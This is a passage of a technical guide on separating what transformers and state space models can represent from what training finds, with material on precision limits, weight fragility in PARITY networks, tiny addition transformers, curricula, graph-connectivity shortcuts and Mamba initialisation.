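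| Format | Spacing just below 1 | Length beyond which neighbouring counts merge | Length at which "odd" rounds to ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | About 17 million | About 3,600 |
| 16-bit half precision | 0.0005 | About 2,000 | About 40 |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | About 256 | About 14 |

The last column assumes everything before the final probability is exact. Reading the sign of the output $s$, or scaling up the output weight, avoids this particular error.

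Rounding can also cause errors before the counts merge. For example, when $n = 100$, the three hidden units at a position where $k - i = 60$ should hold 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61. In bfloat16 they become 151/256, 154/256 and 156/256, and combining them with the factors 1, −2 and 1 gives −1/256, or about −0.004, instead of zero. The signal at the matching position is only 0.01, and many other positions can have similar errors.

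Storing the count as a whole number does not help, since bfloat16 also cannot represent every whole number above 256. Comparisons magnify rounding errors. The comparison units in the manual by Yang and colleagues rise from 0 to 1 along a ramp, and their output is exact only outside it. To separate counts $1/n$ apart, the ramp can be at most $1/n$ wide, so its slope is at least $n$. At $n = 100$, a rounding error of 0.002 in the input can become an error of 0.2 in the output.

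The practical test is to run the model with these weights twice, once in the number format used in the failed training run and once in 64-bit arithmetic. If the answers begin to differ at some input length, the capacity claim should cover only shorter inputs.

The test inputs should include rare cases. Chiang and Cholak's network had perfect accuracy on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, but nearly all random 1,000-bit strings contain between 450 and 550 ones. Their proof covers the other counts, assuming exact arithmetic. A control that relies on testing alone should test every possible number of ones, and it can easily cover all 65,534 strings of 1 to 15 bits.

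### Changing one weight at a time

Perturbing a weight shows how precisely it has to be set. Chiang and Cholak perturbed the weight that computes $k/n$, in the version with layer normalisation and $\epsilon = 0$. Its correct value is 1, where accuracy is perfect and the cross-entropy is practically zero. As they moved the weight away from 1, the cross-entropy oscillated rapidly. They conclude that gradient descent would struggle to recover the solution even after a small perturbation.

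The construction explains the oscillation. If the weight is $1 + \delta$, the network looks for the position numbered $(1+\delta)k$ instead of $k$. For a string with 500 ones, $\delta = 0.002$ moves the match from position 500 to position 501, which is odd, so the answer is wrong. With $\delta = 0.004$ the match moves to position 502 and the answer is right again. Halfway to the first wrong position, at $\delta = 0.001$, positions 500 and 501 contribute about equally with opposite signs and cancel. The weight therefore has to lie within about

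$$\frac{1}{2k}$$

of its correct value, and this tolerance shrinks as the number of ones grows.

A solution can exist and still occupy a very small region of the weight space. Suppose ten weights each have to lie within 0.0005 of a particular value between −1 and 1. If all ten were drawn uniformly from that range, the chance that they would all be close enough is about $10^{-33}$. Training follows the slope of the loss rather than drawing weights at random, but it still has to find a slope that leads towards the region, and an oscillating loss has many slopes that lead elsewhere.

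Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that other PARITY solutions have the same problem. They code the answers as $+1$ and $-1$, add a random change $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to the weights, and measure the average squared change in the output:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

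For a transformer that computes PARITY at all lengths, they prove that this number approaches at least 1 on long strings, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width, however small $\rho$ is. A network that always outputs 0, and so never decides, has a squared error of 1. The argument runs as follows:

1. Attention spreads the influence of each bit thinly. The output can depend strongly on every bit only if layer normalisation magnifies small differences, and for PARITY this magnification has to increase with length.
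2. Layer normalisation magnifies strongly only where the vector it receives has almost no variance.
3. A small random change to the weights usually gives such a vector more variance, so the magnification drops.
4. The changed network depends much less on individual bits and can no longer agree with PARITY on most long strings.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers fewer cases than their conclusion, which is that the fragility Chiang and Cholak observed is unavoidable for any transformer that represents such a function. The theorem requires a width of more than 12 times the number of layers. The hand-built network, with a width of 18 and at least two layers, does not meet this condition, but it would if unused coordinates were added. The theorem also covers only encoders and very long strings. It assumes that weights and positional encodings stay bounded, so it does not cover the four-layer construction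 by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, whose encodings grow with position.

Experiments on short strings agree with the theorem. Hahn and Rofin trained separate encoders for string lengths from 4 to 30 and kept the runs that learned the task. For PARITY, the trained weights became more fragile as length increased. For MAJORITY and FIRST, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew.

A fragile solution still proves capacity, provided the weights work after rounding. The perturbation test indicates how hard the solution would be to find, and it is most informative when the experimenter reports each weight's tolerance at a stated input length.

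### Continuing to train from the working weights

The experimenter can test whether training would keep the solution if it found it by continuing to train from the working weights, with the same data and settings as the failed run. If the model moves away from the solution, then the solution may not be a minimum of the training loss. In that case, better initial weights or a longer run may not help, and the experimenter has to change the data or the loss.

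In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) examined whether the weights of a hand-built LSTM, a type of recurrent network, could correctly predict the next symbol in strings of $m$ a's followed by $m$ b's. The network counts up for each a and down for each b, and is correct for every $m$. They also trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and seeds. The trained network with the lowest validation loss was correct for every $m$ up to 72 and reached 77.3% accuracy on strings with $m$ up to 1,500.

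Without training the hand-built network further, Lan and colleagues calculated the loss at 51 × 51 points on a plane through its weights, spanned by two random directions. With the usual penalties on the size of the weights, L1 (the sum of absolute values) and L2 (the sum of squares), they found points with lower loss and lower test accuracy than the hand-built network.

Part of this result comes from how the network was built. Many of its weights are 127 or larger, to push the LSTM's internal switches fully on or off. At the weakest setting tested, the L1 penalty was about 250 and the L2 penalty about 37,000, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.36. Penalties that large favour almost any network with smaller weights.

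The plain cross-entropy did not single out the correct network either. A trained network had a slightly lower training loss than the correct one, 0.357 against 0.358, but only 65% test accuracy. A finite sample never matches the true frequencies exactly, so a network can lower its training loss by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

Lan and colleagues then replaced the penalty with the length of a code that describes the weights, an approach called minimum description length (MDL). The code writes each weight as a fraction, so 2/5 needs a shorter code than a number with many digits. Under this objective, the hand-built network was the lowest point on the plane. The plane covers very little of the weight space, so this does not prove that the network is the overall minimum.

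In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started small recurrent networks from perfect or nearly perfect weights and trained them for 1,000 epochs by gradient descent. The table shows how much the test loss exceeded the best possible value.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
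| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Matching brackets | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every run ended with a higher test loss than it started with. Without a penalty, the loss rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, measured with a single random seed, so these networks may still have been counting almost correctly. The increase was clearer with penalties. Gradient descent cannot optimise the MDL code, because the code length jumps as weights change. With a search that randomly mutates the weights and keeps the better networks, MDL stayed within 0.8% of the best possible test loss on all six tasks, whereas L2 ended as much as 39% above it.

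Neither study tested transformers. An experimenter who applies the test to a transformer should judge the result by accuracy, not by whether the weights move. A network that is always right on a yes-or-no task can still lower its cross-entropy by enlarging its output weights, so the weights will change even if the algorithm stays the same.

The step size needs attention too. Chiang and Cholak trained with Adam, an optimiser whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.0003. Four such steps in one direction exceed the tolerance of 0.001 for strings with 500 ones. A model can thus leave a genuine minimum because the steps are too long. The training loss helps to separate the possible causes:

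| Training loss | Test accuracy | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls or stays level | Stays high | Training can keep the solution but did not reach it from random weights |
| Falls | Falls | The data or the loss favour another solution |
| Rises | Falls | The steps are too long for such a narrow region; repeat with a lower learning rate |

### A checklist for judging a control

Six questions decide whether working weights prove the capacity of the model that failed to train:

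1. Do both networks have the same depth, heads, width, MLP size, normalisation and $\epsilon$?
2. Are the frozen values and the positional encoding those of the failed run?
3. Did someone test whether the removed information comes back through special tokens, padding or the data format?
4. Does the model do all the work itself, without extra tokens or help from a program outside it?
5. Do the weights give the right answers in the number format of the failed run, up to the longest input claimed?
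6. Do the tests include rare inputs as well as random ones?

Two more help to explain why training missed the solution:

7. How far can each weight move before accuracy drops?
8. What happens to the training loss and the test accuracy when training continues from the working weights?

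## Comparing with training from scratch and finding why it misses

Weights that pass these checks prove that the ablated transformer can represent a solution. The claim that training does not find one needs separate evidence, because a single failed run may only reflect an unlucky seed or too few steps. If training still fails with other seeds and more steps, the experimenter can look for the cause in the loss landscape, the training data or the initial weights.

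### What it takes to say that training finds no solution

The training runs must use the same architecture as the working weights, with the same frozen parts. They also need several seeds, because success is often all or nothing. If a procedure succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ failures, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

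$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every training run fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 26% for 10 runs, 10% for 30 and 3% for 100. Ten failures in a row could therefore still come from a procedure that works one time in four.

The experimenter should tune the optimiser separately for the ablated transformer, since the learning rate that suits the full model may not suit the ablated one. There must also be enough training data to rule out solutions that fit the examples but don't generalise.

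Whether training finds a solution can depend on how many steps it is given. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a transformer with 2.8 million parameters to predict the outputs of a hidden function on the numbers 0 to 15. The function either adds a constant modulo 16 or is an arbitrary permutation, and the model has to infer which from the examples so far. In one run of 150,000 steps, the model stayed on a plateau for 80,000 steps and then suddenly learned to tell the two apart. If the run had stopped at 75,000 steps, it would have counted as a failure.

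A complete claim might read: "None of 30 seeds reached 99% accuracy within 200,000 steps, at the best of five learning rates, with new examples at every step." The claim is still true if someone later succeeds with 400,000 steps.

### AdderBoard: hand-coded and trained adders

The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. It collects both hand-coded and trained solutions. The contest grew out of an experiment in which he asked two AI coding agents to train such a model. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644.

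By April 2026, the record for the smallest trained model had fallen to 62 parameters, and the record for hand-coded models was 10. Both record-holding models got every test sum right.

| | Hand-coded record | Trained record |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 | 62 |
| Layers | 1 | 1 |
| Width | 2 | 3 |
| Attention | 1 head of dimension 2 | 1 head of dimension 4 |
| Hidden MLP units | 2 | 2 |
| Positional encoding | RoPE with period 19 | RoPE with base 3 |

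The gap between 10 and 62 parameters does not prove that training failed, because the two records use different architectures. The hand-coded weights prove that the 10-parameter architecture can represent a solution, but the leaderboard lists no attempt to train that architecture. Someone would have to train it from many random seeds to find out whether training misses the solution.

The counting rules also affect the gap. Weights that share one value count once, and positional encodings count only if they are learned. The hand-coded record's RoPE period of 19 is therefore not counted, although it is part of the design. A formula also generates the digit embeddings from a few numbers. The figure of 10 thus understates how much of the solution a person supplied.

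Other rules keep the computation inside the model. The model must contain self-attention and produce the answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input. The surrounding code may run this loop but may not pair up digits or track carries. Papailiopoulos's test is that the same code should work for a different task when other weights are swapped in.

The model can still use its own earlier output to track carries. Suppose it writes the lowest digit first, and the two digits in some column add up to 9. If the model wrote 0 there, a carry arrived and has to pass on to the next column, but if it wrote 9, no carry arrived.

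The investment firm Paradigm runs a separate contest with stricter rules. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, the organisers run the generation loop themselves and count frozen parameters and most stored constants as well as trained weights. These rules prevent entrants from hiding part of a solution in a stored table of constants.

AdderBoard's "trained" category is broader than training from scratch. It allows any general-purpose training algorithm, and one 275-parameter entry uses a compressed version of a trained 311-parameter model. That entry relies on copied weights under the definitions used here.

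The trained record also shows that a problem with training can look like a limit on how small the model can be. Several participants saw accuracy drop sharply at around 800 parameters. Others later got far below that number by sharing weights between matrices, restricting their rank and changing the order of the training examples.

### A curriculum that made success repeatable

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained adder with 57 parameters. The model has one layer, one attention head and two hidden units in its MLP. The April leaderboard lists Zarechnev's earlier 67-parameter model but not this one.

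In a typical successful run, the model spends about 20,000 steps learning to get 50–70% of the individual tokens right, while getting almost no complete sums right. The share of correct sums then jumps from 0% to over 90% within a few thousand steps.

Random training pairs contain few long carry chains, which are the hardest cases. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so each further column makes a chain ten times rarer. Zarechnev first used a mix with 30% carry-focused examples and removed them once token accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the examples were added back, and the cycle repeated. In the improved curriculum, the share of carry-focused examples starts at 80% and gradually decreases on a fixed schedule.

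About 1 in 10 seeds succeeded with the old curriculum, and 3 out of 3 succeeded with the new one. If the success rate were still 10%, three successes in a row would have a probability of 0.1%, so the improvement is probably real. But three runs can't establish a rate of 100%, since a procedure that works 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row in 6% of cases. The architecture also changed slightly between the two sets of runs, from 75 to 74 parameters. Zarechnev lists one working seed for the 57-parameter model.

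He calls the difference between trained and hand-coded sizes a "discoverability gap". His trained model is 1.43 times as large as a hand-coded model of 40 parameters and 5.7 times as large as the later 10-parameter record, although nothing about training has changed. The ratio compares the smallest models people have found so far in two separate searches, so it doesn't measure how much extra size training needs.

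Zarechnev also concludes that carry detection "genuinely requires" two hidden units, because a model with one unit reached only 60% token accuracy. As the first section explained, a failed training run cannot show that two units are necessary.

### An adder with convolution in place of attention

Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, replaced attention with a short convolution, which adds up neighbouring positions with the same trainable weights for every input. His construction uses the weights 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If $S_i$ is the sum of the two digits in column $i$, counted from the right, the convolution computes

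$$S_i + 0.1\,S_{i-1} + 0.01\,S_{i-2}.$$

The last digit of the whole-number part is then the digit of the answer. For 58 + 67, the column sums are 15 and 11. The second column gives $11 + 1.5 = 12.5$, so its digit is 2, which matches the tens digit of 125. An MLP can extract the digit with a sawtooth function, and Liu needs three ReLU units for it.

The method fails if columns $i-1$ and $i-2$ both add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right. This happens with probability of about $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5\%$, which matches Liu's estimate of 99.5% accuracy. However, that is the accuracy for one digit, and the error can occur at eight places in the answer. Only about 96% of complete sums would therefore be correct, which is below AdderBoard's threshold. A fourth convolution weight of 0.001 would raise the share of correct sums to about 99.7%.

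Liu estimated that around ten parameters should be enough. In practice, he found weights of such different sizes difficult to learn, and some ReLU units can get stuck at zero. A two-block network with 181 parameters did learn, and the weights in its first convolution were roughly in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, as in the hand construction. The extra parameters seem to have helped training find a pattern that a much smaller network could also express. But this is only suggestive, because Liu did not report a test of the small construction or a success rate over seeds.

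### Finding the step that fails

When a task has several steps, training on each one separately can show where the difficulty lies. Dalal and colleagues did this for a harder version of their task, in which each sequence renames the 16 numbers at random and begins with a header that gives their order. Their transformer failed to learn this version, as did larger ones with up to 316 million parameters, 112 times as many as the original.

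A model that only had to decode the header reached 100% accuracy. When it also had to do modular arithmetic with the result, accuracy was 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The difficulty is therefore in combining the two steps, not in reading the header.

The failures of the larger models make a lack of size a less likely explanation, but they do not replace a capacity control.

### PARITY and the loss landscape

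Chiang and Cholak's failed PARITY runs meet only some of the requirements above. The runs used a standard initialisation and the Adam optimiser. Chiang and Cholak report that many other settings also failed, but they do not give the number of seeds, the training budget or the settings they tried.

Hahn and Rofin did train transformers to compute PARITY, one string length at a time. Their encoders had two layers, two heads and a width of 128, and were trained on 10,000 batches of 1,024 random strings. At short lengths, the models could have memorised the answers, since there are only about one million 20-bit strings and training used about ten million examples. But there are 34 million 25-bit strings, so training left out at least two thirds of them, and 39 runs still converged. Whether a transformer can learn PARITY therefore depends on its size and on whether it has to handle many lengths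 at once.

The theory of Hahn and Rofin explains why longer strings are harder. It uses $as_n(f)$, the average sensitivity of a function $f$ on strings of length $n$. They prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

Here $C$ grows with the size of the weights and $H$ is the number of heads. Blowup measures how strongly the layer normalisations magnify small differences, multiplied over all layers. When the right-hand side grows with length, either the weights or the magnification must grow too, and strong magnification makes a solution fragile.

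The table compares the main term of this bound with the fragility, or sharpness, of the trained models described earlier. Hahn and Rofin trained ten models for each function and length, and measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Main term at $n = 30$ | Main term at $n = 1{,}000$ | Rise in sharpness per extra bit |
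|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | $n$ | 3.0 | 12 | 0.050 |
| MAJORITY | about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.0018 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00006 |
| Mean of the bits | $1/n$ | 0.003 | 0.00001 | −0.00002 |

Sharpness rose about 28 times as fast for PARITY as for MAJORITY. At about 30 bits, it was already close to 1, the limit that the theory gives for very long strings.

The course of training fits this account. At 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, so the models had to enter a steep region of the loss landscape to solve the task. Hahn and Rofin point out that their theorems describe the landscape, not the path training takes through it. The theorems therefore make it plausible, but do not prove, that gradient descent misses the solution.

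Another experiment reduced the sensitivity but kept the same task. Hahn and Rofin had a model write down the parity after each bit, so that each new value depends only on the previous value and the next bit. Sharpness then stayed low even at about 300 bits. An experimenter can use the same test on a failed ablation. If the model learns the task with written intermediate steps, high sensitivity is a likely cause of the original failure. However, this model computes the answer over many steps, so its weights do not prove that it could give the answer in one step.

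Sensitivity also affects which function a transformer learns when several fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin created random yes-or-no functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings reached flatter minima when fitting the learned functions than when fitting the true ones.

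The loss landscape can hinder training through small gradients as well as sharp solutions. In NoPE models, for example, positional attention grows slowly because the gradients are too small at the start.

### Training data that reward a shortcut

Even when the model can represent a suitable solution, the training examples can favour another one. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model receives a graph's edges and must report, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

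A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Adding layers and searching over training settings did not help.

To explain this, they analysed a simplified transformer without softmax or MLPs, in which each layer appends its output to the vectors instead of adding it. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbouring nodes and for every node with itself. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^k$ is positive exactly when node $j$ lies within $k$ steps of node $i$. The model works as follows:

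1. The input is $h_0 = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
2. Each layer computes $\frac{1}{n}\text{ReLU}(h W h^\top)h$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. If $W$ is the identity, the first layer multiplies $I + A^2$ by $[I, A]$, so its highest power is $A^3$.
3. The next layer again multiplies three such factors and reaches $A^9$. After $L$ layers, the model has information about nodes up to $3^L$ steps away.

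The model can therefore solve every graph whose diameter, the largest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most $3^L$. Ye and colleagues also prove that this limit is exact for models with non-negative weights. If the graphs have enough nodes, any such model fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$.

For two layers the limit is 9, which is the diameter of the ten-node chains. In experiments, a standard two-layer transformer had the same limit, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the failure on chains.

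The alternative to the algorithm is a shortcut based on degrees, that is, on how many neighbours each node has. In a random graph, two nodes with many neighbours are probably connected. Ye and colleagues show that, if the weights treat all nodes alike, they split into one part that follows edges and another that computes such global statistics. Each kind of graph affects the second part differently during training:

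- A connected graph with a diameter above $3^L$ contains pairs that the algorithm cannot link. The shortcut lowers the loss on these pairs, so training strengthens it.
- In a disconnected graph, the shortcut wrongly links nodes in different components, so training weakens it.

The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. If graphs within the limit dominate, the shortcut disappears and the algorithm remains. The proof assumes non-negative weights and a particular loss function, but the experiments did not force the weights to be non-negative.

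The remedy is to train only on graphs that the model can handle. A standard two-layer transformer trained on graphs with diameters of at most 9 generalised to the chains. Its weights also complete the capacity argument, since they show directly that a standard transformer of this size can solve the chains.

The hardest graphs within the limit need to stay in the training data. With a one-layer model, whose limit is 3, a maximum training diameter of 3 gave the best overall results. A maximum of 2 produced a model that did not generalise to longer chains, and a maximum of 4 made the algorithm hard to learn. A small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

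These results mean that training an ablated transformer and its full model on the same data is not always a fair test. Suppose the full model has three layers and a diameter limit of 27, and removing one layer lowers the limit to 9. Training on connected graphs with diameters from 10 to 27 then pushes the full model toward the algorithm but the ablated one toward the shortcut. The experimenter can repeat both runs using only examples that the ablated transformer can solve.

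### A better starting point for Mamba

The initial weights can be an obstacle as well. State space models such as Mamba, which replace attention with a summary of fixed size, are known to be poor at copying a string from their input. There is a real limit on what they can represent. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derive it by counting:

1. After reading the string, the model can use only its summary to produce the copy.
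2. If the summary has $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states, the model can produce at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ different copies.
3. There are $D^L$ strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols, so the share of random strings that it copies wrongly is at least

$$1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}.$$

To copy at least half of all strings, the summary needs at least $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits. This bound is far below the sizes used in practice. A string of 50 letters contains about 235 bits, which would fit into eight 32-bit numbers, while one Mamba layer with 1,024 channels and a state size of 32 stores 32,768 numbers. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not learn to copy even if its summary is large enough.

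Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, tested whether the initial weights caused the failure. They had noticed that a Mamba model with one added attention layer learned to copy easily, so they set the initial weights to make Mamba's layers resemble attention.

In the notation used for MOHAWK, Mamba compares a query-like vector $c$ with a key-like vector $b$, and the factors $\alpha$ normally shrink the weights of older tokens. The new initialisation makes four changes:

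- It sets the factors $\alpha$ close to 1, so that old tokens remain in the summary.
- It sets Mamba's step sizes close to 1, so that all channels behave alike. Together with the first change, this turns the layer into linear attention.
- It makes the matrices that produce $c$ and $b$ similar, so that matching vectors receive large weights.
- It starts the short convolution before each state space layer as the identity, which leaves the tokens unchanged.

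Trockman and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these changes with ten seeds each, on strings of 50 characters. In the first version of Mamba, only the change to $\alpha$ clearly helped, and the change to the convolution was somewhat harmful. In Mamba-2, the changes to $\alpha$, to the two matrices and to the convolution all helped. Together they brought many runs to 100% accuracy, even on strings longer than those in training.

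With this start, a Mamba-2 model with a state size of 32 copied about as well as one with a state size of 512 and the usual start. An experimenter who had tested only the usual start might have concluded that copying needs a state 16 times as large. With the structured start, a two-layer model could also learn to copy strings of up to about 4,000 characters, whereas with the usual start it had difficulty at 1,000.

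The structured start contains some information about the solution, because Trockman and colleagues designed it after studying a model that could copy. Training still has to find the rest, since the weights are partly random and the other layers have to learn to represent positions. Fine-tuning a Mamba model pretrained on general text gave similar results. Trockman and colleagues also copied a single layer of a pretrained model into every layer of a new one. The layers that helped most already had values of $\alpha$ near 1 and similar matrices for $b$ and $c$.

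### How much help the model needs

The experimenter can learn more about a failure by adding help in small steps. The table orders the aids by how much of the solution they give away.

| Aid | What it gives away | What success shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning, more seeds or more steps | Nothing | The model can learn the task from random weights, and the first settings were inadequate | Dalal and colleagues' run with an 80,000-step plateau |
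| Curriculum or filtered data | Which examples matter | The model can learn from random weights, but the original data or their order got in the way | MicroAdder, graph connectivity |
| Structured start | The kind of operation the solution uses | Training can complete the solution from a suitable starting point | Mamba on copying |
| Trace supervision | Every intermediate step | Training can learn the steps when it does not have to discover the algorithm | ALTA's relative program for PARITY |
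| Teacher | The outputs, and often the internal activations, of a working model | Training can reach a solution when it has more detailed targets | Phi-Mamba |
| Full weights | The whole solution | A solution exists | The hand-built PARITY network |

The results are most informative when one level fails and the next one up succeeds. If a curriculum fails on 30 seeds and a structured start succeeds on most of them, the starting values are a likely obstacle. If only the full weights work, the experimenter knows a solution exists but has no training procedure that finds it.

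The order is approximate. A teacher may reveal less than a complete trace of the algorithm if it supplies only its final predictions, and more if it supplies every attention matrix. Aids can also fail for reasons specific to the aid, as distillation did when a student with the same architecture as its teacher failed to match it.

As with the earlier controls, success at any level proves capacity only if the final model works without the aid.

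The full model should be trained with the same aid. Suppose a curriculum raises the ablated transformer from 0 to 8 successes in 10 runs and the full model from 2 to 10. The curriculum makes the task easier for both, and the removed part may still help training. If the full model instead succeeded in all 10 runs without the curriculum, the curriculum has made up for most of what the removed part contributed to training.
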